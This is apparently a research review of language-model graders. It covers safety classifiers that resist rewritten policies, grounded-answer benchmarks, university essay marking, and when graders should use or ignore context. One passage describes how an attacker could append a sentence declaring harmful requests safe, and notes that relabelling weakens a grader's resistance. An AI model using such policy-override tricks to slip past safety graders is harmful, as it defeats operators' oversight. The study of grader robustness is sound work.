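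Removing the base policy changed accuracy by no more than 0.02. The graders had evidently learned an idea of safety in training that was close enough to the policy that the written version added almost nothing. Ordinarily comparing a grader's scores with human labels would therefore not reveal that it was ignoring its instructions. The operator would find out only after adopting a policy that differed from the one the model had learned.

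Alloula and colleagues also gave the graders an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most graders could follow it, scoring above 95% on a set of texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects. In a harder test, the graders applied the policy to the multilingual requests, which were all safe under it because none mentioned sport. Most graders still labelled them correctly, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong.

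### What replacing the labels shows

To test whether the word "unsafe" was part of the problem, the researchers had the graders sort each request into class 1 or class 2, using a prompt that did not mention safety. The subjects and severity levels stayed the same. The graders changed their verdicts in response to policies A and B more than twice as often as before, though still less often than they should have.

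If the graders had misunderstood the requests or been unable to apply the new rules, different labels should not have helped. The graders had much of the necessary ability, but the association between certain subjects and the word "unsafe" seems to have kept them from using it. Random sensitivity to wording is a less likely explanation, because rephrasing the safety prompt in three other ways left most graders' accuracy about the same.

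The two prompts differed in more than their labels, though. The safety prompt defined high and low severity and told the grader that high severity meant unsafe. The sorting prompt instead listed, subject by subject, what belonged in each class. Some of the improvement may come from these more direct instructions. Most graders succeeded with the ball-sports policy, which also used severity levels. That counts against this explanation, but the policy was only three lines long. An experiment that kept the sorting prompt and changed only "1" and "2" back to "unsafe" and "safe" would separate the effect of the labels from that of the instructions.

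More changes did not always improve accuracy. Accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons under the new policies, most clearly from 57.5% to 68.1% for multilingual requests under policy A. But for multilingual requests with replies under policy B, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than chance. An operator who wants to hide the purpose of a safety task from the grader should first check the new verdicts against human labels.

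### Answers based on supplied documents

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench, the test in *Does Context Matter?*, to measure how well graders use supplied documents. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with the source text, and puts the criteria in a fixed order:

1. If the documents don't contain the answer, a refusal beats an invented answer. If they do, a real answer beats a refusal.
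2. Between two real answers, the one that stays closer to the documents wins.
3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

In one pair, the question is who has the first pick in the NBA draft, and the supplied article is about the 2015 draft. Both answers correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. One adds that the Los Angeles Lakers received the first pick in 2018, which the article doesn't mention, so that answer loses under the second criterion. Some pairs come from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote or altered one answer to fail a particular criterion.

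Every grader saw each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and had to choose correctly both times. Random choices would succeed 25% of the time. OpenAI's o1 did best of 20 models with 55.3%, ahead of o3-mini (52.6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (51.9%). Its average conceals very different results:

| What decides the pair | o1 on questions (%) | o1 on summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | 96.0 | – |
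| The documents do not contain the answer | 48.4 | – |
| Faithfulness | 84.4 | 59.2 |
| Completeness | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Conciseness | 15.3 | 27.0 |

The 15.3% for conciseness is worse than chance, which suggests a steady preference for the longer answer even though the instructions favour the shorter one. The result for unanswerable questions likewise suggests a preference for substantive answers over refusals. When Xu and colleagues told the graders only the criterion that decided each pair, results improved most for conciseness and unanswerable questions, but the gains were small overall. So finding the deciding criterion in the ordered list was not the graders' main difficulty.

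These preferences look much like the trained priors of safety graders, but the benchmark can't establish that. It always includes the documents, so it measures accuracy with context, not how the verdict changes when context is added. A grader may also fail because it misread a long document, and accuracy generally fell as documents and answers grew longer. A correct choice also doesn't prove that the grader applied the right criterion. Based on GPT-4o's check of six graders' explanations, counting only choices made on the right grounds would lower their accuracy by about 20 points.

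Newer work has improved on some of these results, mainly with small models trained for grading. In *RAGferee*, Coman (2025) trained graders of 7 to 24 billion parameters on only 4,000 pairs of answers based on documents. On ContextualJudgeBench, these graders beat general reward models (graders that output only a score) of 70 billion parameters or more by 15.5 percentage points. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), most open-weight and specialist graders did only slightly better than chance, and a small Ministral model trained partly on material from the benchmark did best. That test showed each pair once, so chance was 50% and its scores aren't comparable with o1's 55.3%. Many of its graders preferred shorter answers, unlike o1, but they tended to prefer an attempted answer to a justified refusal, as o1 did.

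Current models may be able to exceed the 55% figure. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 84.86% on JudgeBench, a related test that uses the same strict scoring but has no supplied documents. Refusals may still be a weak point. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted contradictions in source passages to test whether graders noticed them, and the graders' apparent false alarms were concentrated in refusals and in answers that acknowledged conflicting evidence.

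### Marking for three universities

A university's standard is harder to state than a safety policy, because much of it is what its markers have come to expect. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, picked the most accurate prompt for each model and tested it on the rest. The table shows agreement with the human marks as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most.

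| Grader | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| Average of the three marks | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.415 |

GPT-5.4 was the best single grader at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. The best prompt also differed for each model. Depending on the prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100, but GPT-5.4's only from 8.8 to 9.5. A trial at one university with one prompt would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model marks elsewhere.

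The averaged marks were off by 3.1 points more at Manchester Met than at Cambridge. Only 0.4 points of this difference came from Manchester Met's wider mix of grades. The rest came from less accurate marking of work within the same grade bands. Some of that may reflect inconsistency in the human marks, since each assignment had only one official mark and, in earlier studies of similar material, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

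All three models squeezed their marks towards the low 60s. On average, they marked work nearly 12 points too high when humans had given it below 50, and nearly 12 points too low when humans had given it a first (70 or above). Random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because running a model again gave almost the same marks. Averaging the models' marks couldn't remove the problem either, because the models mostly made the same errors.

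Corsi and colleagues summarise the compression with a regression slope. A difference of 10 points between two human marks corresponded to a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points between the machine marks. But the slope mixes two things:

slope = *r* × (spread of machine marks / spread of human marks)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of marks, and spread means standard deviation. A second human marker who used the full scale but whose marks correlated with the first marker's at 0.6 would also have a slope of only 0.6.

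Some compression is desirable for a grader that struggles to tell good work from bad. If its average mark is right, its squared error is lowest when its marks are spread *r* times as widely as the human marks, where *r* is the correlation between the two. Gemini compressed more than this at Cambridge, with a spread of 0.46 times the human one and a rank correlation of 0.58, while Claude compressed less at Nottingham, with a spread of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.46. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the machine marks to match the human spread, the average error rose. Choosing the prompts by squared error may also have favoured cautious marks. The more basic problem is that the models often disagreed with the human markers about which work was better.

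### Did the graders lack the local standard or ignore it?

The written rubrics didn't help. Compared with no rubric, the full rubric made hardly any difference to Claude or GPT-5.4 and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. At first sight, the graders didn't apply the rubric, much as the safety graders didn't apply a new policy. Murugadoss and colleagues (2025), whom Alloula and colleagues cite, likewise found that the best graders did better without detailed instructions.

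But a rubric contains only part of the standard. It may require "excellent critical analysis" in a first-class essay without showing how much analysis markers expect from a second-year student. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that even experienced markers in the same department interpret criteria differently. The models received no marked assignments showing how each university applied its rubric, so they lacked some of the local standard.

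Two of the models also seem to have used local information when the prompt supplied it in a usable form. Telling the models what share of assignments received each grade reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by almost half a point, but didn't help GPT-5.4. An added instruction to avoid bunching marks in the middle helped none of them and made Claude less accurate. A grade distribution is easier to use than such an instruction, which doesn't identify which assignments deserve higher or lower marks.

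The models seem to have relied partly on general features of academic writing in place of the missing standard. Measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length and similar features, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the averaged machine marks but only 11.1% in the human marks. Averaging inflates the first figure by removing noise, but the figure for individual models was still 32% to 36.5%. Complex sentences were associated with higher machine marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks.

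The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed. Giving the models marked examples from each university would test whether they lacked the standard, and a deliberately altered rubric would test whether they ignored it, just as policies A and B tested this for safety.

### One expert's standard or everybody's

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) supplied such examples in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*. They collected 3,109 expert scores on 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts used the same written rubric to score up to six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. An idea too vague to assess received no further scores.

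The experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was between −0.11 and 0.06 for the specificity of ideas. It was 0.33 to 0.47 for innovativeness, but −0.40 for technical validity in computer science. When experts give different scores, a grader can't match them all, however well it follows the rubric.

Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts disagreed about exact scores but agreed more about which ideas were strong. They listed the ideas each expert scored above their own median, then, for each pair of experts, divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. Most results were between 0.33 and 0.57. But two random halves of a long list would score about 0.33 on this measure, so the agreement on strong ideas was often modest too.

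They then compared three kinds of grader. One received only the rubric. A pooled grader also saw up to nine examples scored by experts other than the one whose score it had to predict, and a personalised grader saw examples scored by that same expert. The examples always came from different patents. With four Qwen3 models, examples usually brought the grader closer to the expert, and the expert's own examples usually worked better than other people's. GPT-5 mini gave a similar but uneven result:

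| Quality scored | Agreement with the expert, pooled examples | Agreement with the expert, own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| Need for the product | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.048 | 0.257 |

One expert gave an idea about customising medical-records software an innovativeness score of 2 out of 5. The personalised grader also gave it a 2, describing it as a known use with some unexplored details. The pooled grader gave it a 4, describing it as plausible but not obvious. The two graders described the idea in much the same way but applied different thresholds for how novel an idea must be to score highly.

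These results suggest that graders working from a rubric alone lacked part of the standard and could learn some of it from examples. The personalised Qwen3 graders did more than copy how generous the expert was. They also picked out the expert's above-median ideas better on five of the six qualities, which a uniform rise or fall in scores could not explain. The exception was innovativeness, the quality on which the experts agreed most, so other people's examples may have been nearly as informative as the expert's own.

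A model that accurately predicts an expert's score may still judge the idea badly. The dataset doesn't record which products succeeded, so it can't show whose standard was best. A company that wants to know how its investment director would rank 500 ideas has good reason to use that director's past scores. If it wants to know which ideas will sell, an average of several experts' scores could be more accurate, even if it matches none of them closely, because copying one person also copies that person's mistakes.

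### Resistance as a safeguard

Some graders should not accept a new standard. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have deliberately made safety graders resistant to changed instructions, and that a more adaptable grader is easier to mislead. For example, someone could end a harmful request with a sentence saying such requests now count as safe. Even a genuine operator should perhaps not be able to make a grader label child sexual exploitation safe. On this view, the Claude models that labelled dangerous requests unsafe under the ball-sports policy did the right thing.

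That is a good argument for resisting some policies, but it doesn't fit the overall pattern. For the multilingual requests and those with new terms, policy B only made the rules stricter. There is no safety reason to resist a stricter rule, yet with the ordinary labels, accuracy was lower under policy B than under the base policy in all four comparisons. Policy A was stricter about sexual content and more lenient about self-harm, so separate results for the two subjects would show whether the graders resisted mainly the lenient half.

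Replacing the labels with numbers also weakened the resistance, so the resistance is poor protection against an attacker who can rewrite the prompt. Safety training does not necessarily produce a rigid grader. Llama Guard and Nemotron did badly with the ball-sports policy, but Alloula and colleagues do not list GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply written policies, among the graders that struggled. GPT-5.2 was consistently one of the most steerable graders and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the least. Across all 13 graders, steerability was not reliably linked to accuracy.

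If a developer wants limits that no operator can change, the grader should report when a policy crosses them. The graders in these experiments could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so an operator could not tell from a verdict which policy had produced it.

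## When a grader should ignore context and when it should use it

Researchers have criticized some graders for changing a verdict when the context changed and others for keeping it. Both criticisms can be fair, depending on which information a score should reflect. There are good arguments both for showing a grader only the item and the standard and for giving it more information.

### The case for ignoring context

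The case for invariance has three premises: like items deserve like scores, scores must be comparable across settings, and context invites prejudice.

Two applicants who submit the same proposal, word for word, can deserve different scores if they differ in their ability to carry it out. "We will calibrate the sensors ourselves" is a sound plan from a team with a calibration laboratory and a poor one from a team without one. The premise that like items should get equal scores therefore can't require equal scores here until someone has said which differences count. It still rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the scores to differ, who must name a difference and show that it affects feasibility.

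Comparability matters because people who use a score often haven't seen the item. An employer compares degrees from different universities, and a developer compares this month's chatbot with last month's. Guerra and colleagues point out that two studies of the same group of AI agents could reach different conclusions because one grader read the agents' discussion and the other did not. But comparability only requires that the grader get the same kinds of information for every item. If the grader sees every applicant's budget, the scores remain comparable, while scores that ignore budgets may compare proposals on the wrong thing. So the operator need not withhold context, but should decide before grading which facts the grader will see and supply them for every item or for none.

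The best evidence on prejudice comes from medicine. In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor judges how each patient has fared. An assessor who knows which patients received the new drug may be more inclined to see improvement in them, so many trials blind assessors by withholding that information. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of whether blinding affects results. Three of them, covering 83 trials, compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.92). If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 30%, unblinded assessors would typically report a cut of about 40% (0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60).

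The size of the effect depends on how much room the assessor has for judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01, or practically no effect, for objective and subjective outcomes pooled together, but 0.64 in a study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Language-model graders showed a similar pattern in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, where a low earlier score lowered marks for creative writing much more than for code.

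The evidence on anonymous marking in universities is more mixed. Liverpool John Moores University's guide *Anonymous marking* gives the usual reasons for it. A name can suggest ethnicity or gender, and markers may be generous to students who have done well before. Experiments support these concerns. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 20 studies in which 1,935 graders learned something irrelevant about a student, such as ethnic background, physical unattractiveness or poor earlier work. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or about three marks if marks have a standard deviation of eight.

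Yet hiding names seems to have changed little in practice. *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking* (Hinton and Higson, 2017) analysed the records of 30,674 students at a British university that introduced anonymous marking in 2005. According to Times Higher Education's *Blind marking ‘does little’ to reduce student attainment gaps*, some attainment gaps between groups narrowed by 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, while the gap between white and Asian students in coursework widened by 0.3 per cent. Gaps also narrowed in oral exams, where anonymity is impossible.

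These results count against the idea that biased marking caused most of the gaps at that university. Groups can differ because of schooling or other causes that precede the marking. The results are weaker evidence about individual marks. *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* notes that some examiners may punish students with minority names while others reward them for exceeding low expectations. Both are unfair, but together they might leave the average gap unchanged.

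*Against anonymity* (2025) argues that anonymous marking does harm, because teachers who know their students and negotiate marks with them are better placed to reduce inequality. That may be true of human teachers, especially when they give feedback. But a language model that marks each essay in a fresh conversation has no relationship with the student, so the argument gives little reason to show it the student's name.

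### The case for using context

People often ask graders to score fitness for a purpose. A summary of a drug trial can be excellent for a specialist and useless to a patient, so a grader needs to know who will read it to judge how good it is. But once purpose counts, almost any fact about an organisation can look relevant, and a grader can justify almost any score. To limit this, the operator can write down the purpose before grading and score fitness separately from other qualities. Camuffo and colleagues give an example of a form for business models with separate fields for fit, novelty, implementability and risk. If a fact about the company's finances raises the novelty score, the separate fields make the mistake easy to see.

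Standards can also legitimately differ. A university expects less of a first-year essay than of a final-year one, so an 8 under one standard may be a 5 under another. This misleads people only when the score is reported without its standard. Motorcyclists and lorry drivers take different tests, for example, but the licence shows which vehicle the test covered. A local standard deserves respect if it is reported with the score and if someone with authority over the decision set it before seeing the items, which prevents an institution from inventing it later to excuse a lapse.

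A grader without background facts may misread an item. In the safety experiments by Alloula and colleagues, one request mentions a neighbour's child and appears to be about pocket money, but it includes a basketball player's name that is slang for a sexual act. Explaining the slang changed 38% of verdicts on that request. However, whoever supplies the background facts may be mistaken or may want a particular result. Extra material can also affect a grader's verdicts without adding useful information.

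*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of disturbance in 13 models that read both text and images, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models labelled 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket" on a four-point scale from fully figurative to fully literal. Their instructions were to judge the sentence alone and ignore any picture. Adding a picture of the phrase's meaning in that sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6%, so part of the effect may be ordinary sensitivity to changes in a prompt.

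The pictures did not pull the labels towards what they showed. When a model gave different labels with the matching and misleading pictures, the misleading picture shifted the label towards its own meaning only 37% of the time. Agreement with the majority of human annotators also barely changed, at 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one, so the label changes fixed about as many errors as they introduced.

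This is a good reason to leave out material irrelevant to the score, but the grader still needs to know what a slang term means.

### A criterion of relevance

A grader should use context that sets the standard or is admissible evidence about the item, and ignore the rest. Evidence is admissible if it helps to show what the correct score is and the rules of the assessment allow the grader to use it. For example, a writer's first language may help to predict an exam mark, but the rules of a fair exam don't allow the grader to use it.

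Let *Q*<sub>*s*</sub> be quality as standard *s* defines it, *x* the item and *e* the admissible evidence. The score should be the grader's best estimate of that quality:

score(*x*, *e*; *s*) = E[*Q*<sub>*s*</sub> | *x*, *e*]

Any other information *u* should make no difference:

score(*x*, *e*, *u*; *s*) = score(*x*, *e*; *s*)

Two items are then alike if they have the same *x* and *e* under the same *s*, which completes the premise about like items.

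What belongs in *e* depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a hospital asks a grader for two scores on a leaflet for patients going home after a hip operation, one for how well written it is and one for how well it suits this hospital.

| Added fact | "Well written" | "Suitable for this hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| The medical director wrote the leaflet | No change | No change |
| The leaflet says to ring the ward at any hour, but the line closes at 6 pm | No change | Lower |
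| A third of the patients read little English | No change | Lower, unless there are translations |
| The hospital now requires a picture of every exercise, and the leaflet has none | No change | Lower, because the standard has changed |

The same grader should therefore ignore the telephone hours when it scores the writing and use them when it scores suitability. A single figure for its sensitivity to context would combine appropriate uses of context with inappropriate ones. The table also depends on what "well written" means. If it means easy for these particular patients to read, their level of English is relevant to the writing score too. The hospital has to specify which meaning it intends, because the grader can't infer it from the leaflet.

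### Three hard cases

A student who has been learning English for six months writes a simple, mostly correct essay. If the score certifies a level of English, the six months are irrelevant, because an employer wants to know how well the student writes now. If the score is for a beginners' course, the grader should apply the course's lower standard to everyone who takes it. If the score is for progress, the grader needs an earlier essay by the same student, although in ordinary marking that essay could introduce the sort of bias that Malouff and Thorsteinsson describe. A teacher who wants to encourage the student can do so in the comments, without misrepresenting the student's level.

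Suppose a plan for a medical device needs £2 million before the first sale. A large firm could pay this from its reserves, but a company with £80,000 in the bank could not. A grader judging whether the applicant can carry out the plan should therefore consider the applicant's finances. Its reserves and credit are better evidence than its size or name. If an experimenter changes only the reserves, the feasibility score should change, but the scores for novelty and clarity should stay the same.

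A fund that supports small firms may dislike this result, because those firms' ambitious plans will score badly. But a higher score wouldn't make the device affordable. The fund could offer to pay more of the cost, which would add to the applicant's means and justify a higher score, or it could fund the plan despite the low score if it is willing to take the risk.

Safety verdicts are difficult because "high stakes" can mean two things. A grader should score a chatbot's reply partly on the harm that could follow if someone acts on it, because that harm is part of how dangerous the reply is. The consequences of the verdict, such as the withdrawal of the chatbot, should affect the threshold for acting on the score, not the score itself.

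Suppose the grader estimates a probability *p* that a reply is harmful. Letting a harmful reply through costs *C*<sub>miss</sub>, and blocking a harmless one costs *C*<sub>block</sub>. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* · *C*<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − *p*) · *C*<sub>block</sub>

which is the same as

*p* > *C*<sub>block</sub> / (*C*<sub>block</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05. A reply with a probability of 0.2 should pass in the first setting but not in the second, although its score is the same in both.

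If the grader also adjusts its estimate for the stakes, they get counted twice, because the operator's threshold already reflects them. A reply with a 4% chance of being harmful should pass even the strict threshold of 5%, but if a cautious grader doubles the estimate to 8%, the reply will be blocked. A grader makes the opposite error if it becomes lenient because a low score would mean retraining.

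Separating the estimate of harm from the threshold applied to it requires calibrated probabilities. Of the replies that receive a 0.2, human labelers should judge about one in five harmful. The grader must also give more than a one-word verdict, which hides the threshold inside the model. Alloula and colleagues' description of the task suggests an alternative. The grader could report only the subject and severity of a request, and an ordinary program could apply the policy. Making the policy stricter would then mean changing a table rather than giving the grader an instruction it might not follow. Alloula and colleagues asked their graders only for final verdicts, so their experiments don't show how well this would work. It would still fail whenever the grader misjudged the severity.

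### A test with two sides

Suppose an operator adds relevant information to 100 items, and 15 of the verdicts should change as a result. Suppose also that three graders had every verdict right beforehand. The first then changes nothing, the second changes the right 15 verdicts, and the third changes 15 that it should have kept.

| Grader | Flip rate | Needed changes made | Other verdicts kept | Correct verdicts afterwards |
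|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes none | 0% | 0 of 15 | 85 of 85 | 85 |
| Changes the right 15 | 15% | 15 of 15 | 85 of 85 | 100 |
| Changes 15 wrong ones | 15% | 0 of 15 | 70 of 85 | 70 |

The best and worst graders have the same flip rate, so an operator looking for the highest rate could not tell a perfect grader from one that is wrong 30 times. Choosing the lowest rate instead would select the grader that ignored the new information.

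The reason is that the flip rate combines two quantities. Let *π* be the share of verdicts that should change, *H* the share of needed changes that the grader makes, and *K* the share of other verdicts that it keeps:

flip rate = *πH* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *K*)

Many combinations of *H* and *K* give the same flip rate. For instance, a grader that makes nine of the needed changes and six needless ones also has a flip rate of 15%, and it gives 88 correct verdicts.

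Accuracy ranks these graders correctly, but it can overrate a grader that never changes its verdicts. If only two verdicts in 100 needed to change, that grader would still be 98% accurate, so it is better to report *H* and *K* separately. *H* + *K* − 1 shows whether a grader changes the right verdicts. It is 1 for the perfect grader, 0 for a grader that never changes its verdicts or changes them at random, and −0.18 for the one that changes the wrong 15.

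Fifteen items are too few to measure *H* well. A grader that makes 12 of the 15 needed changes has an estimated rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 96%. A better test would include roughly equal numbers of items whose verdicts should and shouldn't change. The experimenter should also run the unchanged prompt twice, because random variation between runs lowers *K* and can produce some of the needed changes by chance. Since real graders make mistakes even before the context changes, the experimenter should also check the final verdicts against human labels.

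The picture experiment tests only whether a model keeps its label when it should, because none of the pictures should have changed a label. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass without reading the sentences. They could also test whether a model changes its label when it should, because their source has a literal and a figurative sentence for every phrase and they used only one of each pair. If they kept the picture and swapped in the other sentence, a good grader would ignore the picture and change its label.

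### Can a grader have both virtues?

Some evidence suggests a trade-off between ignoring irrelevant context and using relevant context. Among the safety graders that Alloula and colleagues tested, those more sensitive to relevant explanations tended to be more sensitive to irrelevant ones too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites earlier research in which prompts that reduced bias often made models less sensitive to relevant information as well. Claude Opus 5 fits this pattern, since it resisted users' suggestions but also neglected credible sources.

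The comparison across graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation between repeated runs could by itself make the two kinds of sensitivity correlate. Responsiveness also doesn't seem to be a single trait, since the graders that made the most use of new facts were not consistently the best at following new policies.

A simple model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, shows what a trade-off would and wouldn't imply. Suppose each piece of context pushes the grader towards the other verdict, and the verdict changes if the push exceeds a cut-off. In this made-up example, the push averages 0 for irrelevant context and 2 for relevant context, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

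| Average push from relevant context | Cut-off | Needed changes made | Needless changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Raising the cut-off makes this grader steadier but also makes it miss more of the needed changes, which limits what an operator can gain by adjusting a given grader's cut-off. A grader that distinguishes relevant from irrelevant context more sharply, as in the last row, does better on both measures than the grader in the first row.

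The picture experiment is consistent with this. Seven of its 13 models passed, in at least one set-up, a statistical test of whether they could replace a human annotator. A matching picture changed 15.9% of these models' labels on average, compared with 25.8% for the other six. It changed 10.0% of GPT-5.2's labels, slightly more than the 7.7% that changed when the researchers deleted the instruction to ignore the picture. The models that agreed better with people were also more stable, but the experiment didn't test whether they respond to context when they should.

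Alloula and colleagues recommend a context-sensitive grader for judging misinformation about current events and a steerable one for applying a company's own policy. Until a grader has shown both qualities in a test that measures both, the operator has to choose according to the task.

### Withholding, staging and reporting two scores

An operator can avoid much of the trade-off by removing irrelevant facts from the prompt, so that the grader doesn't have to ignore them. In clinical trials, knowledge of the treatment has to be withheld before the assessment because, as *Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains, no method of analysis can reliably correct for a bias that this knowledge has introduced. The problem is easier to fix with a language model, since an operator can start a new conversation that never contained the information.

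Telling a model to disregard information is a poor substitute for leaving it out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They measured how far the log-odds of "yes" moved from the same model's value when the prompt mentioned neither. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

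| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models ignore the information moved their answers further from their blind answers, though most attempts reduced the average differences between groups. Part of this movement was a general shift towards saying yes. Large shifts on this scale don't always change a decision, since going from 99.9% to 99.99% certainty is a shift of 2.3. Still, the models could not reproduce their blind judgments on request.

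The models came much closer when each was given the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the redacted case. In another test, with 60 disputes between the user and someone else, Qwen2.5-7B followed the blind copy's answer 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. Both were more likely to follow it when it favoured the user. Taking the blind verdict directly is therefore safer for the operator than letting an informed model review it. The operator should also do the redacting. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it wrote for its copy, and Qwen2.5-7B left them in 78%.

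Withholding a name doesn't always work, even with human reviewers. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* describes a study that anonymised 1,200 grant applications. Some reviewers worked out who had written them, and scores for Black scientists did not improve.

When some qualities need context and others don't, the operator can grade in stages. For the medical device, the grader could score clarity and novelty from the plan alone, then score feasibility in a new conversation that includes the applicant's reserves. The new conversation should leave out the earlier scores because they might influence the new one. Camuffo and colleagues describe a more detailed version for complex constructs. The model extracts quotations as evidence, a check confirms that they appear in the source, the model scores each indicator, and a preregistered rule combines the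 scores. If a final score looks wrong, the researcher can trace the problem to a particular stage.

When the relevance of a fact is disputed, the operator can have the work graded with and without it and report both scores. Suppose the sensor proposal gets a 6 with neither the budget nor the university's name, a 4 with only the budget added, and an 8 with only the name added. The two changes are equally large, but only the budget is clearly admissible. Averaging the 6 and the 8 would keep half of the name's effect. The foundation should instead ask what equipment the university would provide and grade the proposal again with that answer in place of the name.

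Reporting two scores, one with the added facts and one without, at least doubles the number of model calls. It also lets people choose whichever score suits them unless the operator has decided beforehand which one counts. The operator can use a sample of items with trusted human scores to help decide. If the scores given with the added facts are closer to the human ones, the facts are probably helping, provided the human markers did not share the model's prejudices.
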